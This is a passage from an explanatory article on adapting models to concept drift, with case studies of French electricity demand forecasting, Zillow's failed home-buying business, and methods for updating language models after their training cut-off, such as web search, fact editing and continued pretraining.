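The next step was to adapt models without needing a person to identify the break. In early 2021, a competition asked teams to forecast electricity demand each day for an undisclosed place that used 1.1 GW on average. The winning team described its method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021). It applied Kalman filters to several kinds of model. For a small neural network, it froze every layer except the last and let the filter update that layer's weights.

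Some of their filters again had a break entered by hand, on 1 March 2020. Others used a new algorithm, Viking, which estimates the variances along with the multipliers. If errors become larger than the current variances can explain, Viking can raise Q to adapt faster, then lower it when conditions settle. It still needs starting values and a limit on how quickly the variances may change. Its developers improved it after the competition and reported only the final version. The competition was also an easier test than March 2020, because it began ten months after the lockdown did.

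Wang and colleagues' method, MELO, instead runs corrections with many memory lengths at once. It starts from seven models that stay fixed after 2018. Sixteen correction formulas then adjust and recombine their forecasts. Each formula weights an observation s days old by γ<sup>s</sup>, which gives it a memory of roughly 1/(1 − γ) days. The memories range from 20 to 5,000 days, except in one formula that weights all past observations equally. The credit rule described above combines all the corrected and uncorrected forecasts. A correction can shift the general level of the forecasts, even below all seven originals, so MELO needs no Saturday model.

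Wang and colleagues tested MELO on the lockdown period without giving it the lockdown's date or any information about government policy. The table shows typical (root-mean-square) errors in MW. These are errors in daily demand, so they are not comparable with the half-hourly errors in the 2020 study.

| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown (17 March – 11 May 2020) | Afterwards, to 15 Jan 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
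| Combination of seven fixed models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 |
| TabICL | 670 | 2,944 | 687 |
| TabICL with policy index | 668 | 1,133 | 700 |
| Fixed models plus Viking | 634 | 1,185 | 600 |
| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 |

The best single memory length was about 1,000 days for the period before the lockdown, 44 days during it and roughly 3,000 days afterwards. An operator who had chosen the best memory length in 2019 would have reacted too slowly in March 2020, and one who then switched to 44 days would have followed too much noise by the summer.

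TabICL is a pretrained model that takes all past data as input each day, so it needs no retraining. Even with data up to the previous day, it had the largest lockdown error in the table. Adding a daily index of government responses to the pandemic cut that error by more than 60%. A relevant new input therefore helped almost as much as fast adaptation, although someone has to compile such an index and keep it current. Combining the two also helped, as supplying MELO with forecasts from TabICL with the index cut MELO's error over the whole test from 656 to 602 MW.

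MELO depends on its component models making different mistakes. On two other datasets, where the models' errors were very similar, it improved forecasts by less than 0.5%.

### The winter of 2022–23

European energy prices began rising in summer 2021, and the war in Ukraine then sharply reduced gas supplies. Many French nuclear power stations were also out of service. The government called on people and companies to cut their energy use by 10% over two years.

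In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) measured the fall in French demand during the energy crisis using a generalized additive model fitted to data from 2014–2017. From 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023, demand was on average 10.6% below what the model predicted for the temperature and time of year. RTE, the French grid operator, estimated a 9% fall for the winter. A program that searched 2018–2023 for lasting changes in the average picked out 10 October 2022 and 15 March 2020 as the two most important dates. The fall in 2022 had begun around 5 September, about five weeks before the date the program picked.

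The same study tested fixed and adaptive models during the autumn and winter of the energy crisis. It prints the start of the test period as "2022-01-09", which means 1 September 2022, not 9 January. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) confirms this with a later test on the same benchmark, which runs from 1 September 2022 to 28 February 2023.

| Model | Error without phone data | Error with phone data |
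|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Random forest | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Static Kalman filter | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Viking | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Combination of adaptive models | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Online WeaKL (2025) | 1.5% | – |

The dynamic filter and Viking cut the fixed GAM's error almost in half without anyone having to enter a date. The slower onset probably helped, since it gave the filters several weeks to adjust to the change.

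Online WeaKL, the 2025 method, also keeps the learned curves fixed and varies their multipliers. It assumes that each multiplier changes smoothly over time and calculates the best-fitting path exactly, whereas Viking approximates it step by step. To forecast demand in the energy crisis, the team chose the method's settings using lockdown data from April and May 2020, because those months followed a sudden change. Excluding holidays and the days next to them, its error was 1.17%, compared with 1.33% for Viking and 2.6% for the fixed GAM.

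### What mobile phones added

The phone data came from Orange, which has 30–40% of the French mobile market. The company uses contacts between phones and antennas to estimate how many people are in each of 101 areas. Doumèche and colleagues built a "work index" from the number of people who regularly spend the day in an area but don't sleep there. The index falls at weekends, during holidays and when more people work from home. It came second to temperature in the study's main ranking of inputs by how informative they are about demand.

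Adding an input such as the work index can turn concept drift into input drift. When people stop going to the office, demand on an ordinary Tuesday changes, and a model that has only the calendar and the temperature has no input that explains the change. If the model also has the work index, that input changes too, and its relation to demand may still hold. Doumèche and colleagues found that this relation stayed stable from 2019 to 2022, despite the pandemic.

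But the work index lowered the fixed GAM's error only from 3.5% to 3.3%, whereas adapting the model by updating its multipliers lowered it to 1.9% or less. Presumably the index reflected who was at work but not who had turned down the heating. Adding the index to adaptation gave a further improvement of about 10%, and online WeaKL later reached a similar accuracy using only public data.

The gain may also be smaller in practice, because the test assumed that the index was available on time, while Orange's data take a few days to clean and adjust. The study did not determine how much a delay would reduce the benefit. But a longer record might increase the gain, since the available data covered only July to the start of March in each year from 2019.

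### The price of an update and of an error

These methods take very little computing. Doumèche and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that one graphics chip ran 9,200 versions of online WeaKL, each covering two years, in under two minutes. Viking took more than 45 minutes to run the same number on ten processors, which is still a fraction of a second per version. Because updates take so little computing, an operator has little use for the rules for timing a retraining, and the speed of adaptation matters more than the number of updates.

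The cost of using an outdated model is harder to estimate. According to the 2023 paper, which cites a 2016 review, reducing the forecast error by 1% saves a supplier up to about $100,000 a year for each gigawatt of peak demand. The 2025 paper cites the same review but puts the saving at "several hundred thousand" dollars. If 1% means one percentage point, the gap between the fixed GAM's 3.5% error and Viking's 1.8% would be worth about $10 million a year at the lower figure, for a system with a 60 GW peak. The true amount depends on electricity prices, which reached a record in late summer 2022.

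### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Adaptation has remained useful outside the two crises. In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) fitted models to data from 2018–2023 and tested two-day-ahead forecasts from January 2024 to June 2026. A fixed GAM had an error of 2.16%, and adapting it with a Kalman filter reduced the error to 1.85%.

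The team's own method, SigAdapt, reached 1.66%. It summarises the recent paths of temperature and demand in a set of numbers called a signature. A slow fall in temperature and a sudden drop to the same value give different signatures, so nobody has to design smoothed temperatures by hand. A Kalman filter adjusts the effects of these numbers, and the method combines versions with look-back periods of 2 to 168 days.

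However, a neural network called TiDE, which the team did not update during the test, had an error of 1.72%. It beat the adaptive GAM, and its difference from SigAdapt was not statistically significant. Removing the Kalman filter from SigAdapt raised the typical error by 8%, while removing the signatures raised it by 39%. When there is no sharp break, a better description of the inputs can reduce error more than continuous updating does. This test can't show how well TiDE would have forecast demand in March 2020.

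In all these methods, each update goes straight into the next forecast, without a separate test or approval. Protection comes from the design, in which the curves stay fixed, only a few numbers change, and a combination can return to the original models if the corrected ones do badly. Drobac and colleagues also skip the update on public holidays and on working days between two days off, because demand on such days is a poor guide to the normal level. In the earlier example, one such day could push the next forecast off by 3 GW.

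General-purpose forecasting models don't yet remove the need for local training. Drobac and colleagues also tested Chronos-2, a large pretrained model, without fitting it to French data. Its error was 2.45%, higher than the fixed GAM's, and it did worst on public holidays and in cold spells. The comparison was slightly uneven because Chronos-2 received holiday indicators but not the other calendar inputs. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports average errors from 7.7% to over 14% when such models forecast solar power, wind power and demand without further training, and describes these errors as far too high for operating a grid.

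Better weather inputs can also improve a demand forecast. De Vilmarest, Dumas (of RTE) and Thorey (2026) tested this in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* by running an adaptive GAM with Viking on three weather forecasts, one from the French weather service and two from ECMWF. For 2024, the typical error one day ahead was between 1,000 and 1,072 MW with a single weather forecast. A plain average of the three resulting demand forecasts lowered it to 957 MW, and more elaborate weights did no better that year. The team fitted fixed weights on data from 2021 and 2022 only, because the weather forecasts had changed and older ones no longer represented the current systems.

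Disagreement between the weather forecasts also helped predict unusually low and high demand (the 1% and 99% levels). A separate model of the uncertainty improved these predictions by 14% and 11% with one weather forecast, and by 21% and 17% with all three forecasts and a measure of how far they differed. These extremes matter to grid operators deciding how much reserve capacity to keep ready.

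## Zillow Offers and the 2021 housing market

French electricity forecasters could check each forecast within a day and correct the next one. A company that buys houses to resell may not learn for months whether it paid too much, and it can buy thousands more in the meantime. In 2021, the American property website Zillow bought 9,680 homes in three months, found that it had overpaid, and closed its home-buying business.

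Zillow publishes the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of a home's current value, for more than 100 million American homes. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and put them back on the market. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, short for instant buyers, and they charge owners a fee for a quick and certain sale.

### How Zillow set a price

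Investors who later sued Zillow describe how it usually bought homes in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). Pricing specialists adjusted the Zestimate, and computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change by then. The expected sale price became the initial offer. After an inspection, Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs to set its final offer. An owner who accepted could choose a closing date 7 to 90 days away.

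On its earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said this business required accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. The company aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the homes themselves, because it wanted to earn money from fees and related services such as mortgages. On a $400,000 home, that allowed an error of $8,000.

A forecasting error can exceed Zillow's margin even when prices keep rising. If prices rise by 1.5% a month, a home worth $400,000 today will be worth about $424,500 in four months. If growth slows to 0.5% a month just after the purchase, it will be worth about $408,000. A buyer who had counted on the faster growth would be $16,500 short, about twice Zillow's margin.

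### From the freeze to the closure

When the pandemic froze the housing market in early 2020, Zillow stopped buying homes. It resumed in May, and by August it was buying in all 24 of its previous markets. House prices then rose at a rate that Zillow called unprecedented.

The table shows what followed. The return is Zillow's result on the homes it sold in each quarter, before interest.

| Quarter | Homes bought | Return on homes sold |
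|---|---|---|
| October–December 2020 | 1,789 | +6.7% |
| January–March 2021 | 1,856 | +5.5% |
| April–June 2021 | 3,805 | +5.8% |
| July–September 2021 | 9,680 | – |
| October–December 2021 | 8,594 | −5% to −7% (November forecast) |

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow sold 3,032 homes in the third quarter of 2021, less than a third of the number it bought. In mid-October the company stopped making new offers and blamed a labour shortage. By early November it owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200, according to RISMedia (2021), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

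On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but had signed contracts for before the October pause. Closing the business would cost a further $175–230 million.

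The write-down was based on forecast sale prices, which may have been too pessimistic. The following February, Zillow (2022) told shareholders in a letter that it was selling homes faster and with better results than it had projected. The Real Deal (2022) reported that Zillow still lost an average of about $25,000 per home before interest.

Zillow's share price fell by 32% over two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued the company for misleading them about Zillow Offers. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement needs a judge's approval.

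### An outdated model and a late correction

In early 2021, Zillow's forecasts were out of date and underestimated how fast home prices were rising. As a result, Zillow offered too little, earned unusually high returns and bought fewer homes than it had planned. In May 2021 its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told investors that the company was still refining its models to catch up with the acceleration in prices. Underestimating price growth cannot explain why Zillow later paid too much.

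Zillow's correction for the boom better explains its losses. Parker said in November that the forecasts had not kept up with the boom when the company decided to buy faster, and that price growth then slowed sharply in the second half of the year. Zillow had raised its offers to suit the spring market but had to sell the homes in the autumn and winter. It would probably have lost less money with the old forecasts, even though they were too low for the boom.

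Some early signs of the change were visible by September, when Calculated Risk (2021) quoted Zillow's own analysis that the number of homes for sale had risen since early spring and that price growth had recently softened. Yet Zillow still expected the next figures from the Case-Shiller index, a widely used measure of house prices, to show faster annual growth in July than in June. Those figures were not due until 28 September. The number of homes for sale gave an earlier signal than prices did, but Zillow couldn't use it to determine how far price growth would slow.

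Zillow had also introduced a faster version of the Zestimate in June 2021. It uses a neural network and reacts to market trends several times a week, according to Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate*. The new version gave the company a more current estimate of a home's value but could not predict what a buyer would pay in October.

*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) identifies a different weakness, the Zestimate's overconfidence before the June update. The paper studies a feedback loop in which sellers set their asking prices by the Zestimate, so sale prices tend to be close to it and the algorithm looks more accurate than it is. A company that stakes its own money on such an algorithm may allow too small a margin for error. However, the paper concerns the published estimates, and the offers also depended on later adjustments.

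### Who raised the offers?

According to the investors' complaint, the main cause was a management decision. In spring 2021 Zillow was far behind its purchasing target and its larger competitor, Opendoor. A senior manager called the situation "code red", and the company started Project Ketchup, whose name was a pun on "catch up". Zillow then added automatic surcharges to the prices its algorithm and analysts had calculated.

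A former data scientist quoted in the complaint believed the first surcharge, around the end of May, raised offers by about 4% on average, and that the total reached 7–8% by July. A former pricing analyst recalled that about 10% of offers had a surcharge at first and 90% did by September. The system added $75,000 to his $800,000 price for one home. Analysts could not change the surcharge in their spreadsheets. When they complained it was too high, the machine-learning team insisted it was correct.

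These two witnesses disagree about what the surcharges were. The data scientist said that Zillow had not changed its algorithms and that he was told the company was willing to take more risk. The analyst believed the surcharges reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of each home's value 60 to 90 days later, though he could give no specific basis for this. A better model would have helped only if the analyst was right and the model was following the boom, because in the data scientist's account managers overrode the model.

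Nobody has proved these claims at trial. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), let most of the case proceed, but at that stage it had to assume the allegations were true. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, although Parker's account confirms the company chose to speed up its purchases.

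The reported surcharges are close to what the spring market would have justified. Zillow was earning 5.8% on each home in the second quarter, when it aimed to roughly break even. If the market had stayed the same, raising offers by 7–8% would have produced a loss of roughly 1–2%, still within the company's limit. Zillow instead forecast a loss of 5–7%. On this rough calculation, which relies on one witness's memory, the surcharges eliminated the profit and caused a loss of 1–2%, and the other three to six percentage points of loss came from other causes, such as the slowdown.

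### Sellers who knew more than the model

The sellers' choices may be one of those other causes. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it. If owners know more about their homes than the algorithm does, they are more likely to accept when the offer is too high.

Suppose five homes look identical in the data, but their true values are $380,000, $390,000, $400,000, $410,000 and $420,000. A company's algorithm offers $400,000 for each, the average of their true values. If owners sell only when the offer exceeds the true value, the company buys the two cheapest homes and loses $30,000 in total. If it raises every offer by 5% to $420,000, it buys four homes and loses $100,000, more than three times as much.

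Real owners also accept low offers for a quick sale, which is how an iBuyer can make money at all. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* and found that iBuyers' prices closely followed a simple model based on a home's measurable features. iBuyers also preferred markets where homes sell quickly and automated valuations have small errors. The researchers conclude that a fast offer misses features that are hard to put into an algorithm, which leaves the company with too many of the homes it has overvalued. According to Stanford's business school, they used data from 2013 to 2018 and first published their findings in December 2020, so the explanation predates Zillow's failure.

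Zillow's public evidence that its offers were accurate covered only homes it did not buy. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer said that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. If owners were more likely to accept offers that were too high, the homes Zillow did buy were the ones it was most likely to have overpriced.

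Selection alone cannot explain the sudden change in results, because sellers presumably knew more than the algorithm in the profitable quarters too. But it probably made the later errors more expensive. If Zillow's forecast was too high in one city and too low in another, more owners would have accepted its offers in the first city, so it would have bought more homes where it was overpaying.

### Renovation delays

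Zillow's revenue from homes was $1.2 billion in the third quarter, short of the expected $1.45 billion. The company attributed the shortfall mainly to a lack of capacity to renovate and resell homes. The investors allege that Zillow partly caused this by paying contractors less for the same work until many refused jobs.

A delay raises the cost of holding a home and gives the market more time to move away from the forecast. In a slowing market, a home due to sell in August might sell in November for less than expected. But delays can't be the main cause of the losses, since Zillow expected to lose at least $240 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it did not yet own.

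### Other buyers in the same quarter

The slowdown affected Zillow's competitors too. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median difference between an iBuyer's purchase price and its resale price fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. In several cities the typical home sold at a loss. This supports Barton's view that the market had become harder to predict.

But Zillow had increased its exposure much faster than other iBuyers. All iBuyers together bought about 15,000 homes in the second quarter and 28,000 in the third, according to *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021). Subtracting Zillow's purchases from these totals shows that the rest of the industry bought about 64% more homes in the third quarter than in the second, while Zillow bought 154% more.

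*Groundhog Day* (Blake, 2021) reports that Opendoor sold 5,988 homes in the third quarter, almost twice as many as Zillow, and that its revenue rose by 91% to $2.3 billion. Opendoor was still losing money but stayed in the business. Selling homes faster gave it earlier information about prices and exposed each home to price changes for less time. One quarter is too short to show that Opendoor had a better pricing model, since a company can also do well for a while because it bought fewer homes at the peak.

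### Limiting purchases until the results arrive

More frequent retraining would not have solved Zillow's problem because, as in the simple schedule formula, updates cannot remove the losses caused by delayed feedback. The resale prices of homes bought in July 2021 would not be known until the autumn. The most recent completed sales that July came from a rising market, and a model retrained on them sooner would have predicted that the rise would continue.

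A limit on purchases would have reduced Zillow's losses even with a wrong forecast. The $304 million write-down amounts to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as in the second quarter, with the same loss on each, the write-down would have been about $120 million. It could also have waited for sales results before expanding, for example by testing the higher offers in a few cities first. The drawback would have been slower growth if the boom had lasted.

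That cost was a serious obstacle because Zillow needed scale to make a consistent profit. Barton told investors that the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but that the business would have to grow much larger, and that an error at that size might put the whole company at risk.

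## Language models and events after their training data ends

Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, called the training cut-off, and then fix its weights. The weights hold no information about anything that happened later. If a government falls after the cut-off, the news is public within hours, but the model's weights don't change.

If a government raises the tariff on imported steel after the cut-off, the question "What is the tariff on imported steel?" stays the same but its right answer changes. This is called concept drift. The model still gives the old rate, and nothing in the question or the answer shows that the rate is out of date. A question about a war that began after the cut-off is at least recognisable as new, because it mentions events absent from the training data.

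Training data also covers the last months before the cut-off less fully, because people go on writing about an event for years and the data includes only the earliest accounts. Using Apple's *TiC-LM* benchmark, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) found that models often predicted the Wikipedia facts of a given month best after training on web pages collected years later.

### Chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

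On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it for *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The AI search service Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Claude first answered that it had no record of an invasion as of its January 2025 cut-off, then searched the web and summarised the morning's events, listing ten news sources. Google's Gemini also answered correctly, which Marcus confirms in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

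The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cut-off in September 2024, so its weights were about 16 months out of date. But the cut-off alone cannot explain the wrong answer. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

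The Tow Center attributes such errors to how the system decides whether to search. Searching takes computing power and delays the reply, so an automatic process makes this decision for each question, and it can wrongly judge that a question about today's news can be answered without a search. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used fewer computing resources.

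Others encountered the same fault that week. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that ChatGPT called the capture speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. On 6 January, Earp (2026) described in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* how ChatGPT 5.2 gave and then repeated a false answer about the prize, which the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won three months earlier.

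WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cut-off. CJR called them a product defect, because the companies advertise live search as a way to keep answers current. For ChatGPT, the evidence favours CJR's view, since the product could answer correctly whenever it searched. It also matters whether a chatbot's reply acknowledges that its information may be out of date. Claude's first reply was as outdated as ChatGPT's, but it gave the cut-off date as a reason for doubt, whereas ChatGPT's treated missing information as proof that nothing had happened.

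Search is one of four ways to bring a chatbot up to date.

| Response | What it updates | What it costs | What it leaves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The text the model receives for one question | Time and computing for every question | The weights, and every answer given without a search |
| Editing a fact | One association in the weights | Little computing, but someone has to pick each fact | Other facts that follow from the edited one |
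| Continued pretraining | All or many of the weights, using newer text | Computing, plus repeated later training and tests | Facts that the new text rarely mentions |
| A new model | The weights and often the design | The most computing, plus work for every customer | Everything after its own cut-off |

### How much web search corrects

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured the effect of search on a larger scale. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they turned that day's reports from six BBC services, in six languages, into 150 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Each question was about a detail such as a figure or a place. Six chatbots answered them with web search on. The four best scored between 90% and 96%, GPT-5 scored 85% and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69%.

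The team also ran the same models without search on the questions about the United States and Canada. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing would give 20%, so the models did much better than chance on news that could not have been in their training data. A model that could answer 46% of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score about 57%. Many news reports continue a long-running story whose background is already in the weights.

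With search on, more than 70% of the errors occurred because the search found nothing useful or returned a page on the same topic with different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found an English page that gave the share as 10–12% and answered 10%. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. In another 8% of the errors, the model had suitable evidence but relied instead on its own reasoning or prior knowledge, so outdated training can still cause a wrong answer after a successful search.

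The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false premise, such as a percentage credited to the wrong organisation. These questions covered only US and Canadian news. The table compares the chatbots' scores on them with their ordinary scores.

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions, all regions | Questions with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
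| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

Even the ordinary scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy, which was 16–17 points lower on a day when they had to answer in their own words. The choice of the BBC also favoured some products over others. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts automated copying of its pages and some AI companies comply.

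Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, though longer answers have more chances to contain one.

Search still has the advantages of working within hours of an event and leaving the tested weights unchanged. But something has to trigger it. If a user asks a chatbot to fill in a customs form without asking for news about tariffs, the model may not search and may use the old rate.

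### Changing single facts

A developer can also write a new fact into the model's weights. ROME, a method published in 2022, finds a layer of the network that helps recall a fact. It then uses very little computation to make a small change to that layer's weights, so that the model completes "The president of Venezuela is" with a different name.

But facts depend on one another. A model edited to name Venezuela's new president may still name the old one when asked who commands the country's armed forces. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that editing methods failed to update related facts consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt scored best, which supports using search to supply current facts.

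*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (University of California, Berkeley, July 2026) compared eight ways of updating a model with many new facts. It used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and four copies of Wikipedia made between 20 November 2025 and 1 February 2026. From each pair of consecutive copies, the researchers took 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. They also tested the model on 50 facts that had stayed the same throughout, to see whether updating damaged its knowledge of them.

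An answer counted as right if its score for word overlap with the correct answer passed a threshold of 0.5. If the correct answer is "Buenos Aires" and the model gives "Buenos Aires city", two of its three words are correct and none is missing, so the score is 2 × (2/3 × 1)/(2/3 + 1) = 0.8. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

| Method | What it changes | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
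|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Written instructions, which a program keeps revising | Up to 24%, the best result | Fell from 32% to 26% |
| SDFT | All weights, held close to the previous version's answers | Little learned | Fell from about 30% to 15% |
| GRPO | All weights, with a reward for right answers | 1.6 points above the original model on average | Roughly preserved |
| Cartridges | A small added memory | 0.8 points below the original model on average | Roughly preserved |

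The other four of the eight methods were ACE, SDPO, in-place TTT (a form of test-time learning) and ordinary fine-tuning. ACE resembled GEPA and SDPO resembled SDFT, but both had smaller effects. In-place TTT had little effect.

An appendix considerably weakens the study's most striking claim, that some methods damage a model's knowledge of facts that haven't changed. Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting or the order of a list, so the researchers repeated the test with only real factual changes. They also gave partial credit for partly right answers. In this version, SDFT no longer harmed knowledge of the unchanged facts, but neither SDFT nor ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

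These gains are small. On a 50-question test, an average improvement of 1.6 points is less than one question. GEPA also had an advantage because it chose instructions by their score on the validation set, which contained changed facts. Each round of weight training took only about 16 steps, so longer training might teach the model more. The study shows that a brief update with a few hundred facts is unreliable for a model of this size, but it didn't compare the eight methods with web search.

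The same researchers also trained the model on company filings from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether each company's share price would rise. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while GRPO, which had been the best weight-training method for changed facts, got worse. Keeping the model close to its earlier answers helps when a weak pattern persists from year to year, but makes it harder to replace a fact that has changed.

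### Continued pretraining, step by step

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. Continued pretraining resumes this stage from an existing checkpoint with newer text, so it can teach the model about thousands of events at once without anyone having to list them.

The developer begins by collecting web pages published or revisited since the cut-off and removing duplicates and poor text. Next the developer decides how much older text to replay. In the notation of Li and colleagues, an update in month t has a budget of B tokens. A share α goes to the newest month, and each earlier month receives an equal part of the rest:

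(1 − α)B / (t − 1).

With α = 1/2 in month 101, half the budget goes to the new month and 0.5% to each of the 100 earlier months. With α = 1/t, every month gets about 1%, and the new month's share shrinks as more months are added.

The developer must also choose a learning rate, the size of each training step. By the end of pretraining the rate is so low that the model would learn little from new text, so the developer raises it for the update and then lowers it again. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a standard recipe that combines this "rewarming" with a small amount of old text and makes forgetting close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion parameters. How far to raise the rate depends on the size of the update. Li and colleagues, who made many small updates, got the best results with a peak rate 30 times lower than in the original training.

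After updating a model, the developer has to repeat the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or at least check that its effects have lasted. More training can also weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Continued pretraining against starting again

Li and colleagues tested this procedure on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with three billion parameters on the first month, then updated it on each of the other 113. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years.

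The table shows how much worse each method predicted text than a model trained from scratch on all the data up to July 2024. A negative number means the method did better than that baseline. On web pages, a score of 0.08 means the method's model gave the correct next token about 8% less probability, on average, than the baseline did. The "current" column gives each model's score on pages from the month its training had reached.

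| Method | Training tokens (billions) | Older web pages | Current web pages | Stack Overflow | Maths questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| New text only, learning-rate peak shrinks over time | 440 | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.057 | 0.008 |
| Half old text | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.065 | −0.008 |
| Half old text, learning-rate peak shrinks over time | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.074 | −0.019 |
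| Equal share for every month | 440 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.087 | −0.025 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.056 | −0.028 |

The model forgot a good deal when its training data included no old text. When half the training text was old and the learning rate shrank, it predicted older pages almost exactly as well as the models trained from scratch, using 2.6 times less computing. It also did better on current pages (0.016 against 0.037, where lower is better), because the models trained from scratch were replaced only every two years and so were out of date most of the time.

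Replay improved results on mathematics, where old answers remain valid, but worsened them on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask about software that changes quickly. Li and colleagues found no updating method that beat retraining from scratch on every test. On a set of 22 general tasks, the best updated model in the table scored 50.1, and the one trained from scratch scored 50.6.

The 2.6-fold saving also depends on what the updated model is compared with. The last of the seven models needed only 220 billion tokens, half of what the updated model used over 11 years. A developer who needs a single model and has no old one saves nothing by updating. The saving comes at the next update, which takes about 2.9 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the number needed to train a new model of the same size.

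That holds only if the monthly budget stays fixed. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) calculates that if a developer instead replays all earlier data at every update, the total work after T months is roughly T²/(2K), where K is the number of months between updates. Over two years, monthly updates would process 300 months' worth of data, and quarterly updates 108.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to replay less old data. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) studied small memory modules attached to a model rather than whole models. Updates that replayed half the old records took about half the resources of rebuilding the module and worked about as well as full replay. After thirteen updates without replay, a module performed no measurably better than one that had never been updated.

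Which old text a model reviews can matter more than how much. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from flashcard programs. An old passage that the model predicts well returns after 1 step, then 6, then at intervals that grow about two and a half times each round. If the model predicts it badly, the interval goes back to 1.

The team updated a model with 1.1 billion parameters on changed Wikipedia text. Without replay, which mixes old text into the training data, its accuracy on old facts fell from 54% to 12%. Accuracy was 25% when a fifth of the training text was old text chosen at random, and 49% with the flashcard schedule. The differences were much smaller in a model with three billion parameters, which scored 43% without replay, 46% with random replay and 52% with the flashcard schedule. The questions imitate a test with four options, where guessing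 gives 25%, so a score of 12% suggests that the smaller model often failed to answer in the required form, and part of its drop may not be forgetting.

*Replay on Demand* (2026) selects each training batch from old and new passages together, according to how much the model can still learn from each passage, so the share of old text doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

### Updating recent open models

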